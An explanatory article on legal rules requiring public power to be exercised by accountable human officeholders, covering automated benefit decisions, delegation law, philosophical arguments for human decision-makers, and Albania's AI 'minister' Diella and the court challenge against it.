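# Requirements that state authority be exercised by accountable human officeholders

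## What is a human-officeholder requirement?

A human-officeholder requirement is any rule that allows only a human who holds public office, or someone or something for which that person answers, to validly exercise a public power. Few statutes use the phrase or anything close to it. In most countries the requirement follows from older rules on elections, appointments, delegation and signatures, which legislators wrote when only people could do the work. Governments have since given much routine work to software, and since 2025 some have begun to use AI systems that carry out whole tasks. Lawyers now have to work out whether the old rules require a human in each case or legislators simply assumed that a human would do the work.

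A human-officeholder requirement can be strict or weak. In the strict form, a human must make the decision. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a paper on principles for digital government, proposes requiring "a human agent present in the act of deciding" for a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions, including those that determine fundamental rights, use coercion or cannot be reversed. In the weak form, a machine may decide if an identifiable human answers for it. For example, section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer to make a benefit decision that belongs to the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

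### Power, office and person

Public power is the state's legal capacity to bind people without their consent, for example by taxing, licensing or detaining them, or by refusing them a benefit. An office is a position that carries duties and powers of this kind. An officeholder is the person whom voters elect or a public body appoints to that position, and who can be questioned, disciplined or removed.

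Lawyers use the term "attribution" when the law treats an act by a subordinate or a machine as the act of a particular officeholder or authority. For example, a clerk may refuse a housing benefit claim, but under the *Child Support, Pensions and Social Security Act 2000* the decision is one "of a relevant authority", meaning the council that administers the benefit. Similarly, Estates Gazette explains that once an officer has decided a planning application under delegated powers, the decision becomes the planning authority's own.

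The power also continues when staff change, so a clerk's successor can use it immediately. In a 2014 case about the London borough of Lambeth, which the barristers' chambers 11KBW summarise, the High Court held that a council's delegation scheme need not name the officers who may act, as long as it sets out how to identify them.

Under section 82 of England's Local Government Act 1972, *Validity of acts done by unqualified persons*, the acts of councillors, elected mayors and executive leaders remain valid even if those people turn out to have been disqualified. Ireland's *Local Government Act, 2001* has a similar rule for council committees. These rules exist because thousands of people may have relied on what a disqualified member helped to decide.

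Delegation means passing the exercise of a power from the body that holds it to someone or something else. Discretion is the freedom that a law leaves a decision-maker to choose between lawful outcomes in an individual case. An official who has discretion must use it. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, restates the English rule that the decision-maker must look at individual circumstances and be ready to depart from policy. An official who applies a policy blindly "fetters" the discretion and acts unlawfully.

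Automation is a matter of degree. A fully automated decision has legal effect and is made without any human considering the individual case. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Sales adds an intermediate arrangement, the human "over the loop", who supervises the system but does not take part in individual cases. Rubber-stamping is formal approval without independent thought, which leaves a human in the loop only on paper.

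### Four kinds of rule

Discussions of AI in government often run together four sorts of rule that have different purposes and different sanctions.

| Kind of rule | Question | Mainly protects | Usual result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may hold the office? | Voters and the public | The holder may lose the office; past acts often stand |
| Delegation | To whom may the power pass? | The legislature's choice of decision-maker, and the person affected | A court may quash the decision |
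| Automation | Which decisions may issue with no human considering the case? | People whose circumstances the program does not capture | The decision may lack a legal basis, and a court may annul it |
| Human on demand | When may the affected person insist on a human? | The individual who asks | The authority must look again; the decision may stand meanwhile |

Two other consequences can apply across all the table's categories. The official can be disciplined, which does not change the decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in discussing AI agents in government, notes for example that each Commonwealth official in Australia owes a duty of care and diligence. The decision can also be challenged through an ordinary appeal, which usually concerns whether the outcome was right, regardless of who or what produced it.

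### One refusal, four rules

Suppose a retired tenant in England applies to her council for housing benefit, a means-tested payment towards rent. Her landlord is her nephew. Software compares the claim with past claims and returns a high risk score because the tenancy may not be a genuine commercial one. A clerk in the benefits office sees the score and presses "confirm", and the council sends the tenant a refusal.

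Eligibility rules are little help to her, because the council appointed the clerk to his post and the software does not hold one. Even if she discovered that the council's leader was disqualified when he approved the clerk's delegated powers, his approval would still be valid under section 82. Eligibility rules matter more when a government tries to appoint a machine to a post, as Albania did in 2025 when it named an AI system as a minister.

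The rules on delegation are more promising. Section 101 of the 1972 Act allows a council to act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority. For councils run by a mayor or leader with a cabinet, the *Local Government Act 2000* has a longer list, which also includes "an officer of the authority". Neither list includes a computer, but neither covers every human either. Maldon District Council points out in its constitution that the 1972 Act gives no power to delegate to an individual councillor.

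So the refusal must come from an officer whose post the council's scheme covers. If the clerk's post falls outside the scheme, the tenant can ask a court to overturn the decision, and other people may be able to do the same. Local Government Lawyer describes a 2009 case in which Leeds City Council argued that thousands of its decisions might have been open to challenge if the court had not upheld its scheme.

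If the scheme does cover the clerk, section 101 is satisfied, however briefly he looked at the screen. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Court of Appeal accepted, in a planning case, that the section deals with who takes a decision within a council, not how they take it. The general law of judicial review covers how the decision is taken, and the clerk's click probably broke its common-law rule on delegation. Sales cites a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others, and classes it as an abdication of power. By his account, use of an automated system could be lawful where the human exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. The clerk did none of this checking. A quick confirmation may do no harm in most of housing benefit, which is arithmetic about income,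 savings and rent, but deciding whether a tenancy between relatives is commercial requires judgement about the particular family.

The automation rules also depend on whether the clerk considered the case himself. If he read the file and weighed the score against it, a human made the decision with a computer's help, which few legal systems prohibit. If he only clicked, the decision was in substance automated, and the council may need legal authority for it. Section 2 of the 1998 Act does not appear to provide that authority, because it covers decisions made by the Secretary of State, and the *Child Support, Pensions and Social Security Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* record that local authorities administer housing benefit, unlike other social security benefits. The tenant and a neighbour who is refused pension credit by a government computer are therefore subject to different automation rules,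 even though similar software may have refused both claims for similar reasons.

How much the missing authority matters is debatable. In *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) describes the British approach as "negative authorisation", meaning that public bodies may use AI unless another law prevents it. Sales, by contrast, first asks whether a public body has the legal power to decide in this way at all, and he warns against assuming that a power to delegate to a human extends to a machine. His view seems the safer guide for a council, because the statutory lists specify who may act.

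Other countries would judge the click differently. According to Ferrari Zumbini, Austrian procedural law requires the authorised person to approve a written decision by signature, and the decision must carry that person's name. The Austrian Constitutional Court does not rule out automated decisions in principle, but it requires a specific law that makes the competent authority accountable for them and dispenses with the signature, as Austria's tax code does. Spain defines an automated act as one that a public body performs entirely by electronic means with no civil servant directly involved. A bare click might arguably take the refusal outside that definition, and so outside its safeguards.

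The last kind of rule lets the tenant ask for a human to intervene. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation (the UK GDPR) gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Under the new text, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The person affected can then obtain information, make representations, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

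Oddly, the less the clerk considered the tenant's case, the stronger her right to another review. If he really considered it, these articles don't entitle her to a second human review, because she has already had one. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report written for London councils with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two functions of human review. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a safeguard that the law requires. The tenant will struggle to prove which sort of review she got, since there is evidence that reviewers often show automation bias, a tendency to follow a system's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

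If the council ignores her request, she can complain to the regulator or claim compensation, but the refusal does not lapse as a result. Her most useful remedy is probably the ordinary appeal to the First-tier Tribunal under the *Child Support, Pensions and Social Security Act 2000*. The argument there will be about the tenancy and only incidentally about the clerk.

A clerk might instead spend a morning on the file, telephone the nephew and refuse the claim for good reasons, but hold a post that the delegation scheme does not cover. His involvement would be meaningful, so the data protection rules on automated decisions would not apply. A court could still quash the refusal because he had no authority to make it.

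### Fixed rules, scores and agents

"Software" in the tenant's case could mean three quite different things, and most of the older law had only one of them in view.

Fixed-rule software applies instructions that a person wrote or approved one by one. For example, if income exceeds a threshold, the program reduces the award by a set fraction. The same facts always give the same answer, and an officer can compare each instruction with the regulations before the program goes live. Someone responsible for the computer's operation is therefore nearly responsible for every result. The 1998 Act suits this kind of system well. The Austrian rulings also concern only deterministic programs, and the debate there about AI remains open.

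In statistical scoring, developers choose data on past cases and a target to predict, and a training procedure works out how much weight each feature of a claim should carry. A system is self-learning if data can change its decision rules in this way, without a person writing or approving each rule. The score estimates how closely a claim resembles earlier ones that went wrong, and is not a finding about the claimant. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used such an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases had involved a wrong payment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2024) found that, after three years of real use, the algorithm had wrongly flagged some 200,000 people and about £4.4 million had been spent on pointless checks. The algorithm selected people for investigation but did not itself refuse anyone, so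 a rule covering only final decisions would not have applied to it.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. An agent uses such a model to plan steps, operate other software and finish a task. Government Transformation, reporting on a British trial, distinguishes agents from chatbots by tasks such as filling in forms and booking appointments. In the tenant's case, an agent might request bank records, write to the nephew, judge his reply, draft the reasons and send the letter. Several of these small acts affect her, and there may be no single score for a clerk to confirm. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues more generally that agents act too quickly and in too great a volume for any accountable official to review each act.

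Official figures show that governments are adopting AI rapidly, but they mostly count tools rather than decisions. The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, about twice the previous year's number, according to Government Executive (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. The inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and Global Government Forum (2026) notes that only 1,818 of the uses had reached deployment or a pilot. In Britain, more than 10,000 people asked an AI assistant 26,000 questions in two public pilots (Government Digital Service, 2026), but answering questions about benefits is very different from refusing someone a benefit. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious stated plans. Its framework mandates agentic AI in 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations by 2028, and expressly includes systems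 that make decisions (UAE Government, 2026). In the eleven legal systems that Ferrari Zumbini compared, which do not include the UAE, full automation of decisions was still relatively uncommon.

Older statutes may nevertheless cover the new systems by default. Parliament has amended section 2 of the 1998 Act many times, each time changing the list of benefits it covers, but has left the phrase "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" unchanged. That phrase does not distinguish an agent from a program that adds up pension contributions. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel notes that the section presumes human responsibility and long predates the mainstream use of language models. The Act contains no test of how much an officer must understand about a system, or be able to change in it, to count as responsible for its operation.

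## Why is accountability said to need a human in office?

How much an officer must understand about a computer to be responsible for it depends on why the law requires a responsible human. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five reasons, which lead to different rules. Answerability and sanction support only the weak form of the requirement, in which a machine may decide if a human answers for it. Role-reversibility, the idea that a judge should be someone who could also face judgement, supports the strict form, in which a human must decide each case, but mainly in criminal trials. The arguments from expertise and authorship support requirements somewhere between the two.

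| Argument | Premise about public power | Premise about machines | Human needed, if the argument works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Someone must explain each use of power to a body that can judge it | A machine cannot account for what it did | One who answers for the system |
| Sanction | Whoever answers must face possible consequences | Nobody can dismiss, prosecute or shame a machine | One who answers for the system |
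| Expertise | Agencies hold power because their officials have knowledge and flexibility | Automation gives these up | Officials who understand the system and can depart from it |
| Authorship | Some acts are the state's own only if an officeholder who defers to public judgement does them | A machine holds no office and defers to nobody | One who decides, for acts of that kind |
| Role-reversibility | A judge should be someone who could stand where the judged person stands | A machine can never be a defendant | One who decides each case |

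A separate argument is that power is harder to abuse when many officials must cooperate to use it. This concerns how power is distributed more than accountability for it.

### Someone to explain

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine what an authority publishes. A council that published its fraud-scoring code online would still owe the tenant in the housing benefit example an account of why her claim was refused.

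The actor in this definition can be an agency rather than a human, although only its staff can speak for it. The person who explains a decision can also be someone other than the person who made it. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, a minister or agency head answers to the outside world for the whole organisation, then calls subordinates to account internally. If a minister can answer in this way for a clerk she has never met, it is hard to see why she could not answer for a program.

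When a parliamentary committee asks about a clerk's decision, the minister can have someone ask the clerk. If a self-learning system made the decision, though, the department's inquiries may end at a score that nobody there can interpret. The minister then needs another way to find out what happened.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that American agencies could meet their duty to give reasons by describing the type of algorithm and its objective, and by showing through testing that it meets the objective at least as well as the existing process. An inspector who penalises a food processor for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. To validate an algorithm, an agency could run it on randomly selected cases that officials also decide, and ask a panel of experts to examine the cases where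 the results differ.

The thermometer is a favourable example because its readings can be checked against other instruments. A judgement such as whether the tenant's lease is commercial would most obviously be checked against what officials decided in similar cases. Good test results would help a minister defend the scheme before a committee, but they would be much less useful to a tribunal judge who wants to know why this tenant lost.

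Language models can now write reasons for individual cases as well. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the department hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale argues that written reasons are not enough and that a responsible human must actually think about the applicant's arguments, except in simple, low-stakes cases such as a traffic ticket backed by video or an online fishing licence. Even in those cases, he wants applicants and others affected to be able to appeal to a person.

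If Pasquale is right, answerability leads to the strict form of the requirement after all. He argues partly that a language model merely predicts the next word and has no felt experience of what a refusal does to someone. The point about prediction has little bearing on whether the model's reasons are any good. The point about experience would still apply to a much better model, but it concerns sympathy more than explanation.

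Pasquale's legal support comes from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. The minister had relied on a summary of the representations made to him, and the judges held that he had to consider them himself. But a statute had given him a personal duty to do so, which he could not delegate, and many powers carry no such duty. Pasquale also accepts that a minister need not read every page when the submissions run to more than 700, and that a legislature can spread the duty over more people if there are too many cases.

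Accountability in Bovens's sense also concerns past conduct. Suppose an officer studies the tenant's file only after she complains, and then either defends the refusal with his own reasons or withdraws it. The forum has someone to question and a justification to judge, which is all the definition requires. Pasquale also wants someone to have thought about her case before the council refused her. The state may well owe her that as a form of respect, but accountability alone does not establish that it does.

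### Someone to punish

Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them an authority would only be volunteering information. The consequences can be informal. He gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career were ruined by the publicity. A machine has no career, liberty or reputation to lose, so it appears not to meet this part of the definition at all.

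Organisations have no liberty to lose either, yet the law punishes them. Most Western countries accept that an organisation can be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law. But this reply to the sanction argument is weakest for public bodies. By Bovens's account, most European countries gave them immunity from criminal liability, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted such liability for both central and local government. A fine on a benefits agency also comes out of public money. When sanctions on organisations work, it is largely because the people inside care about budgets and promotions. An agency made up entirely of software would have no such people. Organisational liability therefore shows that the state can punish someone other than the decision-maker, but it does not show that the state can do without humans.

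Some consequences affect the decision rather than anyone's career. Bovens includes among them a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision, and a court can quash a computer's refusal as easily as a clerk's. That helps the tenant who was refused, but it gives nobody much reason to be more careful next time.

If a government names one senior official to take the blame for everything a system does, the punishment may bear little relation to what that official contributed, which Bovens describes as a moral objection to hierarchical accountability. Software makes this worse. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) observe in *Rule by Automation* that the further a designer is from a decision, the more easily the designer can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and that the claim will sometimes be true. For the punishment to be fair, the named official needs real control over whether the system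 goes into use, how staff test it and when it is withdrawn. The *Social Security Act 1998* does not require its responsible officer to have that much control.

Shame, unlike dismissal or prosecution, depends on the relationship between two people. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that citizens have some influence over officials because officials are vulnerable to blame and resentment. People can criticise a machine, but resenting it is pointless. They add that it is also pointless to resent a junior official whose rules leave no choice, since that official may hear the complaint but is not to blame for the outcome. A clerk who must confirm whatever the software proposes therefore gives citizens little of this influence. If this influence matters, officials need some discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram say they are unsure how much it matters.

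### Someone who knows

Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies lose the justification for their power when officials hand their decisions to software they do not understand. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, yet agencies make binding rules and decide millions of cases. Courts have accepted this because the world is too complicated for a legislature to manage alone. Agencies can build expertise, adjust to new conditions and attend to individual circumstances. In Calo and Citron's view, officials who rely on such software give up those qualities.

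The main example comes from Arkansas. In 2016 the state stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, and used an algorithm instead. The system cut the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people were left alone for hours without food or access to a toilet. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and its developers and vendors could not or would not explain it. A court stopped the state from using it. In Michigan, a system for detecting benefit fraud was wrong 85 per cent of the time.

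The Arkansas case is also evidence about answerability, because officials were formally responsible throughout but could not answer questions about the system. An officer must know something about a system to answer for it, and the expertise argument gives a reason to require that knowledge by law.

This is less convincing as an argument for a human in each case. Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits tend to reveal the worst systems, but add that there may be many more that nobody has challenged. They also accept that officials could become expert in the systems they run and that developers could build systems that preserve discretion, though two decades of evidence make them sceptical. They do not want agencies to give up the technology, and they approvingly describe a machine-learning system that helped a North Carolina police force identify officers at risk of misconduct. Pasquale's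 *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) goes further in one respect. By Calo and Citron's summary, it would limit automation in legal work to tools that complement a lawyer's skills rather than replace them.

The premise is also less useful outside the United States. The UK Parliament can give a council a power without citing the council's expertise as justification.

Coglianese also starts from expertise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if expertise means getting the answer right, a more accurate machine adds to it. The US veterans' health service adopted an algorithm to identify patients at risk of suicide because it did better than experienced psychiatrists. Human judgement can also be inconsistent. In one office that hears disability benefit appeals, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case. Among the office's 15 most active judges, some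 granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and others more than 90 per cent.

Coglianese adds that algorithms may be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are. Officials can pursue their own interests, favour the industries they regulate or ignore instructions, whereas an algorithm optimises the objective its designers set. Setting that objective requires stating the agency's goal with mathematical precision, which might push legislatures to write clearer statutes. He says this holds only if the designers are themselves accountable and the objectives match the legislation.

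Much of the difficulty is in that second condition. A statute that promises "adequate" home care does not contain a formula, so whoever writes one makes policy. Citron had earlier described such systems as de facto delegations of rulemaking power, in effect to programmers. Coglianese's claim is most plausible for narrow predictions with an agreed measure of success. It applies less easily to language-model agents, which often receive an agency's goals as instructions in ordinary words, without a single mathematical statement of those goals.

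Calo and Citron make a similar complaint about earlier work in which Coglianese and David Lehr treated an algorithm's objective as the "intelligible principle" that American courts require when Congress delegates power. Calo and Citron think this confuses the legal test with the reasons for having one. An objective may specify what a machine should maximise without giving Congress any reason to trust the agency that runs it.

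Both sides assume that knowing more, or being right more often, makes power legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that much writing on automated decisions makes this mistake by confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. They turn to older theories of why a state may rule, such as consent and democratic authorisation. Their objection seems right, since a private accountant, however brilliant, has no power to tax anyone.

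### Someone who acts for the public

The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel first developed the authorship argument against privatisation, and the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli has made a related case. On this view, even a well-run private prison may be objectionable, because punishment should be the act of the whole community. An officeholder can act for the community by setting aside private views and deferring to public judgement. If a contractor merely happens to treat a prisoner the same way, that treatment does not count as the community's punishment.

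In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) extend their argument to machines. They hold that decisions by AI algorithms cannot count as made in the public's name. To count, a decision must be transparent, open to public participation and open to challenge. They argue that algorithms often fail these conditions because of how the technology is structured, and that this will not change with time.

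Dorfman and Harel ask when the law is justified in treating a computer's output as an officeholder's decision. A statutory rule of attribution does not settle that question, because it only declares that the output counts as such a decision.

The argument about contractors is still hard to apply to machines. One reason to doubt that a contractor acts for the public is that it has interests of its own, but benefits software has none. Supporters of automation could call this perfect deference. Dorfman and Harel's reasoning suggests instead that the software cannot defer to anybody, because it has no judgement of its own to set aside.

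Their three conditions describe a procedure rather than a kind of decision-maker. A fixed-rule program for calculating housing benefit might meet them better than a clerk who acts on a hunch and records nothing, if a legislature debated the program in public, published it in full and opened its decisions to appeal. The claim is also qualified by "often", which is weaker than "cannot". The argument is most persuasive for decisions such as punishment, where it seems to matter who acts as well as what happens, and it proves very little about routine calculations such as housing benefit.

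Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes public administrations as communities of practice. Officials argue with each other and with elected representatives, criticise each other's work and rely on unwritten practical knowledge. She argues that this lets them keep track of what a varied public takes its interests to be. Machine learning relies on a different sort of knowledge and is not part of these exchanges, so on her account replacing officials with it would lose this ability even if engineers solved the problems of bias and opacity.

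Frost's argument is about an institution, not any single decision. A ministry could automate most of its routine refusals and keep enough experienced staff to argue about policy, though after some years there might be nobody on the staff who had ever handled a claim. Frost describes publicness under automation as impoverished, not absent, and calls for administrative law to take account of the loss. Her argument supports keeping enough humans in the administration, with enough to do, but it does not show that one of them must decide the tenant's claim. German constitutional law approaches the same problem through the chain of legitimacy, which links each official to the voters.

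### Someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) is the only one of the five that would exclude a machine however accurate, explainable and well supervised it was. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be subject to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could have been the defendant, and this lets both of them see the verdict as something that a community of equals imposes on itself. A machine could not have been the defendant, and they write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

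A human supervisor does not solve this problem, because the person who answers for a sentencing system has not judged the defendant, even though she may be as vulnerable to prosecution as anyone else.

The argument may not extend far beyond juries. Sparks and Jayaram point out that judges and administrators often hold their posts for decades and decide about people much poorer than themselves. Roles are rarely reversed in practice. If the mere possibility of reversal is enough, the test is too easy to pass. A society that chose its rulers for life by a childhood lottery would pass it, since anyone might have been chosen, but hardly anyone would call that society democratic. If the principle requires actual reversal, it also condemns a good deal of government by humans.

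Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should be open to judgement but denies that the rule must extend to machines. He thinks role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve by different means. One such end is restraint, since people who may face a harsh rule themselves have a reason not to make it harsher. A machine with no interests might not need that check, though the people who set its objectives would.

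Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) respond to doubts of this kind in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* by arguing that the possibility of reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. This gives the argument more substance but also creates a problem. Mercy requires discretion, and discretion allowed one disability judge to grant nine claims in ten while a colleague in the same office granted one in ten.

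Sparks and Jayaram consider that cost serious. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over her, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has some power of this sort, and a benefits official with wide discretion has a little. A citizen can't be subject to a machine's will, because it has none. Its designers do, but they make general decisions in advance, so nobody has to please them when a case is decided. For the designers' own power to be acceptable, Sparks and Jayaram say, elected representatives must authorise the system, people must be able to contest its decisions, and it must weigh only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. They recognise that an appeal to a human would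 bring back some discretion, and suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals too.

Coglianese opposes a right to a human decision because it would preserve human errors in order to keep one human virtue. He wants courts to develop a right to human empathy instead. Machines would decide, and officials freed from paperwork would have time to listen. That would be better than what many claimants get now. But an official who listens to the tenant for an hour and cannot change the refusal has been courteous but has not shown mercy. To show mercy, the official needs the power to change the result, which could be used after the machine has decided, when someone asks. In benefits cases, this would provide most of what Henderson and Brennan-Marquez want from mercy without requiring a human to decide every claim. In a criminal trial, it would not meet their original objection, because a machine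 would still have pronounced the defendant guilty.

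## Can a machine be appointed or elected to public office?

Most constitutions bar machines from public office, but usually by implication. They list qualifications that only a human can meet, and attach duties and penalties to the office that make sense only for a human. A court then has to conclude that machines are excluded, and someone has to bring a case that the court is able to hear. After Albania's government announced an AI minister in 2025, finding such a case proved harder than answering whether software can be a minister.

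### Qualifications that only a human can meet

The US Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be at least 25, to have been a citizen for seven years and to live in the state that elects them. The Appointments Clause covers only how federal officers are appointed and sets no such qualifications. Albania's constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text, reserves local council seats for citizens who live permanently in the area. A judge of its Constitutional Court needs a law degree and 15 years' experience, must swear an oath before the President and must leave at 70. Candidates for the special anti-corruption courts and their close relatives must pass a review of their assets and agree to regular checks on their bank accounts and personal telecommunications.

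A program could formally meet some of these conditions easily. It could recite an oath, and a technician could remove it from its post by switching it off. But oaths and dismissal matter because the officeholder has something to lose, and a program does not. Citizenship is a firmer barrier, although a legislature could in principle extend it to machines. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this seems to have been little more than publicity.

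Legal personhood is not enough to qualify for office either. A company is a legal person that can own property and sue, but it cannot sit in a parliament. Legislators tend to write explicit restrictions when they expect non-humans to take up a role. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a "natural person", meaning a human being, because companies had long served as directors of other companies. Legislators had no similar reason to add those words to the rules on ministers.

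### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. On 11 September that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet who would oversee public tenders. CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025) quotes his description of a cabinet member "who is not present physically but has been created virtually". Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

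According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the President approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. Instead, a decree gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". So the government announced a machine as minister, but the President made a human responsible for it, which is the weak form of the human-officeholder requirement.

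When the new parliament met on 18 September, Rama gave the avatar the floor on the ground that the decree had made it one of his own responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The speech, a three-minute video, included the argument that the constitution speaks of duties and accountability and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", according to *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025). Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

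Diella has probably never decided a tender. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW a month after the speech that it was "just a chatbot". Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found no public evidence five months later that it had become anything more.

### What the constitution says about ministers

Article 100 of Albania's constitution does not state that every member of the Council of Ministers, the country's cabinet, must be a natural person, although DW reports that it requires this. Under the article, the Council sets general policy, meets in private and takes decisions on the proposal of the prime minister or the relevant minister. Its acts are valid when the prime minister and the proposing minister have signed them. These rules assume that ministers can make proposals and sign documents, but the speech had a point about what Article 100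 says.

Article 103 is a much bigger problem for Diella. It allows anyone eligible to be a deputy, meaning a member of parliament, to become a minister. Article 45 gives the right to stand for election to citizens aged 18 or over. Together, these articles exclude a program, although neither explicitly requires a minister to be human. Diella lacks the required citizenship, and Semini quotes the speech as acknowledging this: "True I have no citizenship."

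Other parts of the constitution also suggest that a minister must be a human being. Ministers have the same immunity as deputies, and the special courts can try them for crimes. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is inseparable from a physical person and that person's responsibilities.

The case of Belinda Balluku, Rama's deputy prime minister and energy minister, shows how those responsibilities apply to a human minister. The steps taken in her case would mean nothing if the minister were a program. The special anti-corruption court suspended her, and the government took the matter to the Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 08 Date 06.02.2026* (2026) records a request to interpret ministers' immunity as covering all the procedural guarantees that deputies enjoy. The court left the suspension in force, and Tirana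 Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reported that parliament was then expected to lift her immunity.

### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They challenged Article 2 of the 12 September 2025 decree appointing Rama and a sentence in the 15 September decree appointing his cabinet. They argued that the President had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or in statute.

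The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its statement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), considers three grounds on which it might have had power to hear the case:

- The court can review normative acts, meaning general rules. It held that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister as an individual and did not itself create any powers or structures.
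- It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. The deputies were not a party to any such dispute, and it had not directly harmed them.
- It can review the eligibility and appointment of officials whom the constitution mentions, including ministers. Whatever words the decrees used, the court found no actual constitutional officeholder whose appointment it could review.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the virtual minister as a bodiless AI program that is not a natural person and has no legal capacity or rights of its own. The court held that the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts therefore did not apply to it. The court regarded Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and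 Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

The result is rather odd, because the court largely agreed with the opposition's central point, that a program cannot be a minister, but treated it as a reason not to review the decrees. If Rama had appointed a 17-year-old, the court could have reviewed the appointee's eligibility, but Diella was so far from eligible that the eligibility rules did not apply to it.

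This did little harm here because, on the court's reading, the decrees gave the program no power. It would be more troubling if a later decree put software in charge of a ministry and authorized it to sign orders. The ruling leaves a basis for challenging such a decree. The court stated that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and a decree that claimed to do any of this might well count as a normative act. The ruling is best read as letting a government call a program a minister while it remains a tool. A tender would still need a decision by a human or a body with legal power to make it.

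### Who answers for Diella

The critics' larger worry was that the government could avoid blame. European Western Balkans' *Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, an opinion article by a Tirana editor, argues that the government could steer contracts to favoured companies and present the results as mathematically objective, or attribute an awkward one to an "algorithmic glitch". The article offers no evidence that this has happened. The decree also makes the excuse harder to use, since it names Rama as responsible for how the system functions. But it doesn't specify what he must know about the system or check before a contract is issued. Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* has the same gap.

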